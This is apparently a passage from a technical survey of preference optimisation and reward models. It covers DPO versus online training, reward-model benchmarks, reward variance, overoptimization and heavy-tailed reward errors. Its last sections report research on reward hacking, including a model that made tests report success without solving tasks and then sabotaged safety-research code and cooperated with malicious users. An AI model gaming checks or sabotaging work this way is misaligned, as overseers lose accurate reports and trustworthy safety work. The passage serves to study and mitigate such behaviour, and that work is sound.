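These numbers absorb the part of the preferences that the policy can't express. The penalty restricts them to changes in reward that would leave the best policy under reinforcement learning the same. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on general chat preferences or on pairs made from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro:

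| Method | Trained on chat preferences | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP (penalises a fall in the preferred answer's probability) | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These gains are large, but they don't show that limited capacity was the cause. The theory applies to policies that stay very close to the starting model. Extra parameters that absorb part of each label could also help by reducing the effect of noisy labels.

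Limited data causes a different problem, because DPO's loss doesn't control answers that are missing from the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, so it would counteract a surge in refusals. Raheja and Pochhi describe a 2024 theorem that methods using fixed pairs can guarantee the best policy only if their data covers the answers of every policy they might learn, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's answers. They use the theorem to explain why PPO has beaten DPO when the preference data lacked variety. Wide coverage is not sufficient for DPO, however. It fails in an example from Gopalan and colleagues even though every answer starts with a probability of a third.

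### Implicit and explicit rewards

DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), usually ranks new answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the difference to how each computes its score in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A separate reward model computes the score from a hidden embedding, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, so making "It is Canberra" more likely may not make "Canberra is the capital" more likely, and may even make it less likely.

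In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained on answers that either agreed or disagreed with a statement, then tested on paraphrases of those answers. The explicit models ranked both the original answers and the paraphrases perfectly. The implicit models also ranked the originals perfectly, but were right on only about 2% of the paraphrases. Random guessing would give 50%, so training had taught them to prefer the wrong paraphrase. This was an artificial test with only four answers of each kind. In more realistic tests on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit rewards were again better on paraphrased and translated answers. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code.

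### Fixed pairs, fresh pairs and reinforcement learning

Comparisons between DPO on fixed pairs and PPO change both the data and the algorithm. Swamy and colleagues avoided this by using DPO for both an offline and an online version. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, and both versions started from the same supervised model and used the same human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on these comparisons. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's, and the gap stayed about the same when they used fewer human comparisons.

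They then tested several possible explanations:

- **More training.** A second pass over the fixed pairs did not close the gap.
- **More prompts.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the fresh pairs hardly improved the win rate.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** Fresh pairs still improved a DPO-trained policy when all the original pairs came from one model.
- **Better regularisation.** Both versions used the same loss and the same form of penalty, so this can't account for the whole gap.

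Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning would then need to search only the policies that are best under some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. They tested this on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, fresh pairs improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, fresh pairs gave no improvement.

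Razin and colleagues' 2025 results cast doubt on part of this explanation. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but it produced no valid cycles. So a policy's implicit reward can recognise good answers even when the policy can't write them. Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. This also fits the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L measures only exact wording, but it is less clear why it would lead to the result for two-word summaries. Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis only as the one with the least evidence against it, and most of their evidence comes from a single task and an old family of models.

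Whatever the cause, a 10-point gap is a strong argument for fresh pairs when a good reward model is available. The main argument for fixed pairs is their lower cost (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Developers can also reuse the same dataset for every model they train. Fixed pairs record people's actual choices, while the labels on fresh pairs include the reward model's mistakes.

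Developers can combine training on fixed pairs with training on fresh answers. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a round of training on fresh pairs improved a policy already trained with DPO, without any new human labels. Raheja and Pochhi describe another option, which keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs but computes a KL penalty on fresh answers. This needs no reward model and controls answers that aren't in the dataset, although Swamy and colleagues note that such a penalty doesn't completely close the gap to online training.

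## Whether a higher score means a better answer

A reward model is useful only if the answers it scores higher are better. The easiest test uses pairs of answers that the reward model has not seen and for which the better answer is known. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Developers care about how good a policy becomes when it is trained on those scores, which this test does not measure directly.

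### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests directly whether reward models give better answers higher scores. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing yields 25%. Five categories cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, relevance and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The sixth contains questions with several equally good answers. There, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the right ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

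Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a policy writes several answers and a reward model picks one. With 16 answers per prompt, a reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it chose on seven other tests.

Malik and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy with PPO, using 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model. Reward models that scored below that range did worse, so the benchmark could be used to rule out bad reward models but not to pick the best of the decent ones. Part of the plateau may come from reporting the best checkpoint for each reward model, which hides differences in how soon training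 goes wrong.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave results well below the plateau. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy came from the Tülu line, though both descend from the same pretrained model. Results also dropped, but by less, when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

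In an earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured success by people's votes. They had nine reward models label the same sampled answers to 8,000 prompts, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of labels with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for blind comparisons, then cast 12,190 votes. The best trained model scored 1216, against 1178 for the original model, and four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the original. The model trained on labels from the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

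Accuracy on a separate set of human preferences predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. But with only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with true values from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues had tried many measures. They also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted success slightly better than its average performance, and suggested that a policy can exploit any weak area.

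Reward models' rankings on newer benchmarks still correlate weakly with their rankings in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking in PPO, although two rival benchmarks had lower correlations.

Judges that write out reasons can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. A judge might correctly prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as Australia's capital, but because of the answer's formatting. A policy trained on such verdicts learns about formatting. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, and trained Qwen3-8B with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but with one judge, RRM-32B, the policy's performance on other tests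 collapsed. Depending on the benchmark, 37–62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 20–40% of the other judge's.

Across all seven judges, a judge's accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's performance. Counting only correct verdicts with sound reasons raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. But this difference depends heavily on the one run that collapsed. Without that run's judge, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons still helps, but mostly by identifying a judge that would make training collapse.

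### Reward variance

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while the policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C in the worked example are 0, 1 and 0.5. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.005 ranks them perfectly, but the gradient of its average score is only (−0.002, 0.0018, 0.0002). Another model scores them 0.2, 1 and 0, which wrongly ranks A, the falsehood, above C, the refusal. Its gradient is (−0.10, 0.18, −0.08), so it raises the logit of B, the correct answer, a hundred times as fast.

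Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these gaps by the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt. It is 0.000019 for the first model above and 0.16 for the second. They prove that the time *t* needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit:

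$$t\;\ge\;\frac{c}{(\text{average reward variance})^{1/3}}$$

The constant *c* depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. This holds for the true reward as well as the measured one, however accurate the ranking is. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy takes a long time to leave the flat region. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

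Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would solve the problem in the example, and Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling doesn't help when a reward model gives gibberish a very low score and all plausible answers nearly the same one. GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation restores the size of the update, but also magnifies any errors in the small gaps between the plausible answers' scores.

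Reward variance also depends on the policy, because only answers that the policy is likely to give affect it. Razin and colleagues prove that one reward model can train one policy quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, while a second reward model does the reverse. This could explain part of the drop in *RewardBench 2* when the reward model and policy had different origins. In best-of-N sampling, the size of the gaps between rewards doesn't matter, since a perfect ranking always selects the best of the sampled answers. That fits the benchmark's better record at predicting best-of-N results.

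To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained others to imitate it. The training pairs came from the policy, Pythia 2.8B, from a public dataset, or from both. They also took the true reward and compressed its gaps while preserving the ranking:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
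|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

With RLOO, the compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy had a negative correlation, partly because the comparison included the deliberately compressed model. An average of the two had the highest correlation, 0.94. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

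A second experiment used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters on policies with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The reward model with the highest variance always produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. Developers therefore need a reward model that has high variance and is also accurate.

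*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar case with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed set of answers, but late in training it gave nearly the same reward to every answer in a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge separated the answers better and trained the best policy. The check of late rewards covered only eight groups per judge, but it takes almost no effort to repeat during any training run.

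### Overoptimization

Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score that model gives. True quality usually rises at first too, but then often begins to fall, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. Measuring this with people would require a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

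If *d* is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta_o d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta_o\log d)$$

The coefficient α sets the initial rise and β_o the later decline (β_o is unrelated to the penalty strength β), and both differ between the two methods. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β_o), with a gold score of α²/(4β_o). If α is 1 and β_o is 0.25, the peak gold score is 1.0, at a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from more makes the selected answer worse. If a better proxy lowers β_o to 0.2, the peak gold score rises to 1.25 and occurs at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

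Larger proxies had smaller values of β_o, so one could optimise against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Their design leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what people want.

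The models in that study are now very old, but the pattern has held up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and asked how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons *M*. In a simplified model they prove that

$$\text{gain}\;\lesssim\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

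where *K* is the allowed KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds log(*pM*), moving further from the starting model can't help, because the data contain too little information. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful divergence by only 2.3. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by 40%.

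The square root of log *M* explained 95–99% of the variation in the measured peaks. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well with the smallest proxy, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-*N* sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, not policy training. Their proof also assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalise to such answers.

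Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in answer quality with DPO and related losses, often before the end of the first pass through the data.

Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and train a new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, though slight overoptimization remained. Improvements were small after three rounds.

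Training each round's new reward model on all comparisons so far worked best. Ensembling successive reward models by averaging their scores did no better than using the latest one when the reward models had 70 million parameters, but did almost as well as training on all the comparisons when they had 160 million. Restarting the policy from the original supervised model was the safest choice. A policy that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, because its answers had lost their variety. These models are tiny by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger ones.

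### Heavy-tailed errors

The decline in true quality must come from reward errors that are larger or more systematic than independent, normally distributed noise. If the measured reward is the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed with the same variance as the noise, then on average the true reward rises by half as much as the measured reward. Gao and colleagues show that with normal noise the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the measured one.

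*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward errors that are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. It proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward at a tiny KL divergence from the starting model while giving answers no better than that model's.

The penalty fails because a policy can greatly raise its average reward while barely diverging from the starting model. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*². One answer in 10¹² then has an error above a million. If a policy gave such answers once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaved as before, its average reward would rise by at least 100, but its divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.0017. The true quality would hardly change, because almost every answer would be the same as before.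 No ordinary penalty strength would prevent this, since even at β = 1,000 the penalty would be 1.7.

With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.06. Very large normal errors are so rare that making them common would add more to the divergence penalty than to the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true quality, the best policy reaches ever higher true quality as the penalty weakens.

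Real reward models seem to have light tails, which is the safer case. Kwa and colleagues searched for text with extreme scores in existing reward models, and their results were consistent with this. Developers can also guarantee bounded errors by passing rewards through a sigmoid or using a verifier that outputs 0 or 1. But light tails don't rule out overoptimization, because the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality. The declining gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the errors of real reward models depend on quality. For example, if longer answers are better within the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

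### Exploiting checks against ground truth

A verifier's reward is bounded, but a policy can still learn to earn it without solving the task, which is called *reward hacking*. In an earlier example, a verifier accepted the correct answer B 90% of the time and always accepted D, a single colon, which the policy gave once in 1,000 answers before training. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.05, the best policy gives D about one fortieth as often as B, but with β = 0.01 it gives D about 73 times as often. A moderate penalty can therefore protect against a rare exploit that earns slightly more reward than the correct answer. However, many developers have dropped the penalty for verifiable rewards, and even a strong one can't help much if the true solution is very hard and the exploit is easy.

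*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, from Anthropic, is the most detailed public study of reward hacking in realistic training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (November 2025) trained a model on programming tasks from the company's own training that they knew could be exploited. They first taught the model about possible exploits, through extra documents or a prompt, so the study doesn't show how often a model would discover them unaided. The model learned to make the tests report success without solving the tasks.

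The model also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Training had never directly rewarded any of this behaviour, so a faulty check can do more harm than just letting wrong answers through.

The researchers also measured several countermeasures:

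- **Ordinary safety training.** Training on human preferences with chat prompts restored good behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied prompts were more effective.
- **Preventing the exploits.** If the model never learned to cheat, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.
- **Permission in the prompt.** During training, the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that exploiting the tests was acceptable. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

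The last method is called *inoculation prompting*. The update still makes cheating more likely, but in a context where cheating is allowed, so the model is less likely to generalise to deception and sabotage. This limits the consequences of a bad reward, but the reward still measures the wrong thing and the model still hasn't learned to solve the tasks.

By September 2026, researchers had built benchmarks for reward gaming. *CheatBench* (2026) measures it in AI agents, and BaitBench plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks.

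In a later study, Lai and colleagues trained judges with a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the preference label. On one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter judge from 74.1% to 75.5%. But the share of its correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%, so fewer of its verdicts were both correct and soundly reasoned.

Their countermeasure gives the reward only if the verdict is correct and another model finds that the reasons match a reference explanation. Accuracy then rose to 76.3%, and the share of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%. They used judges of two sizes to train Qwen3-8B, which averaged 53.9 on eight tests beforehand:

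| Judge | Average, judge trained on verdicts | Average, judge trained on verdicts and reasons | AIME 2025, judge trained on verdicts | AIME 2025, judge trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 57.6 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | 59.4 | 61.7 | 64.8 | 67.2 |

Before this training, the policy scored 67.6 on AIME 2025. Training with the smaller judge that had learned only from verdicts therefore raised the policy's overall average but lowered its mathematics score by 9.3 points. Checking the reasons as well recovered most of that loss. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations, so the method still relies partly on that model's judgement.
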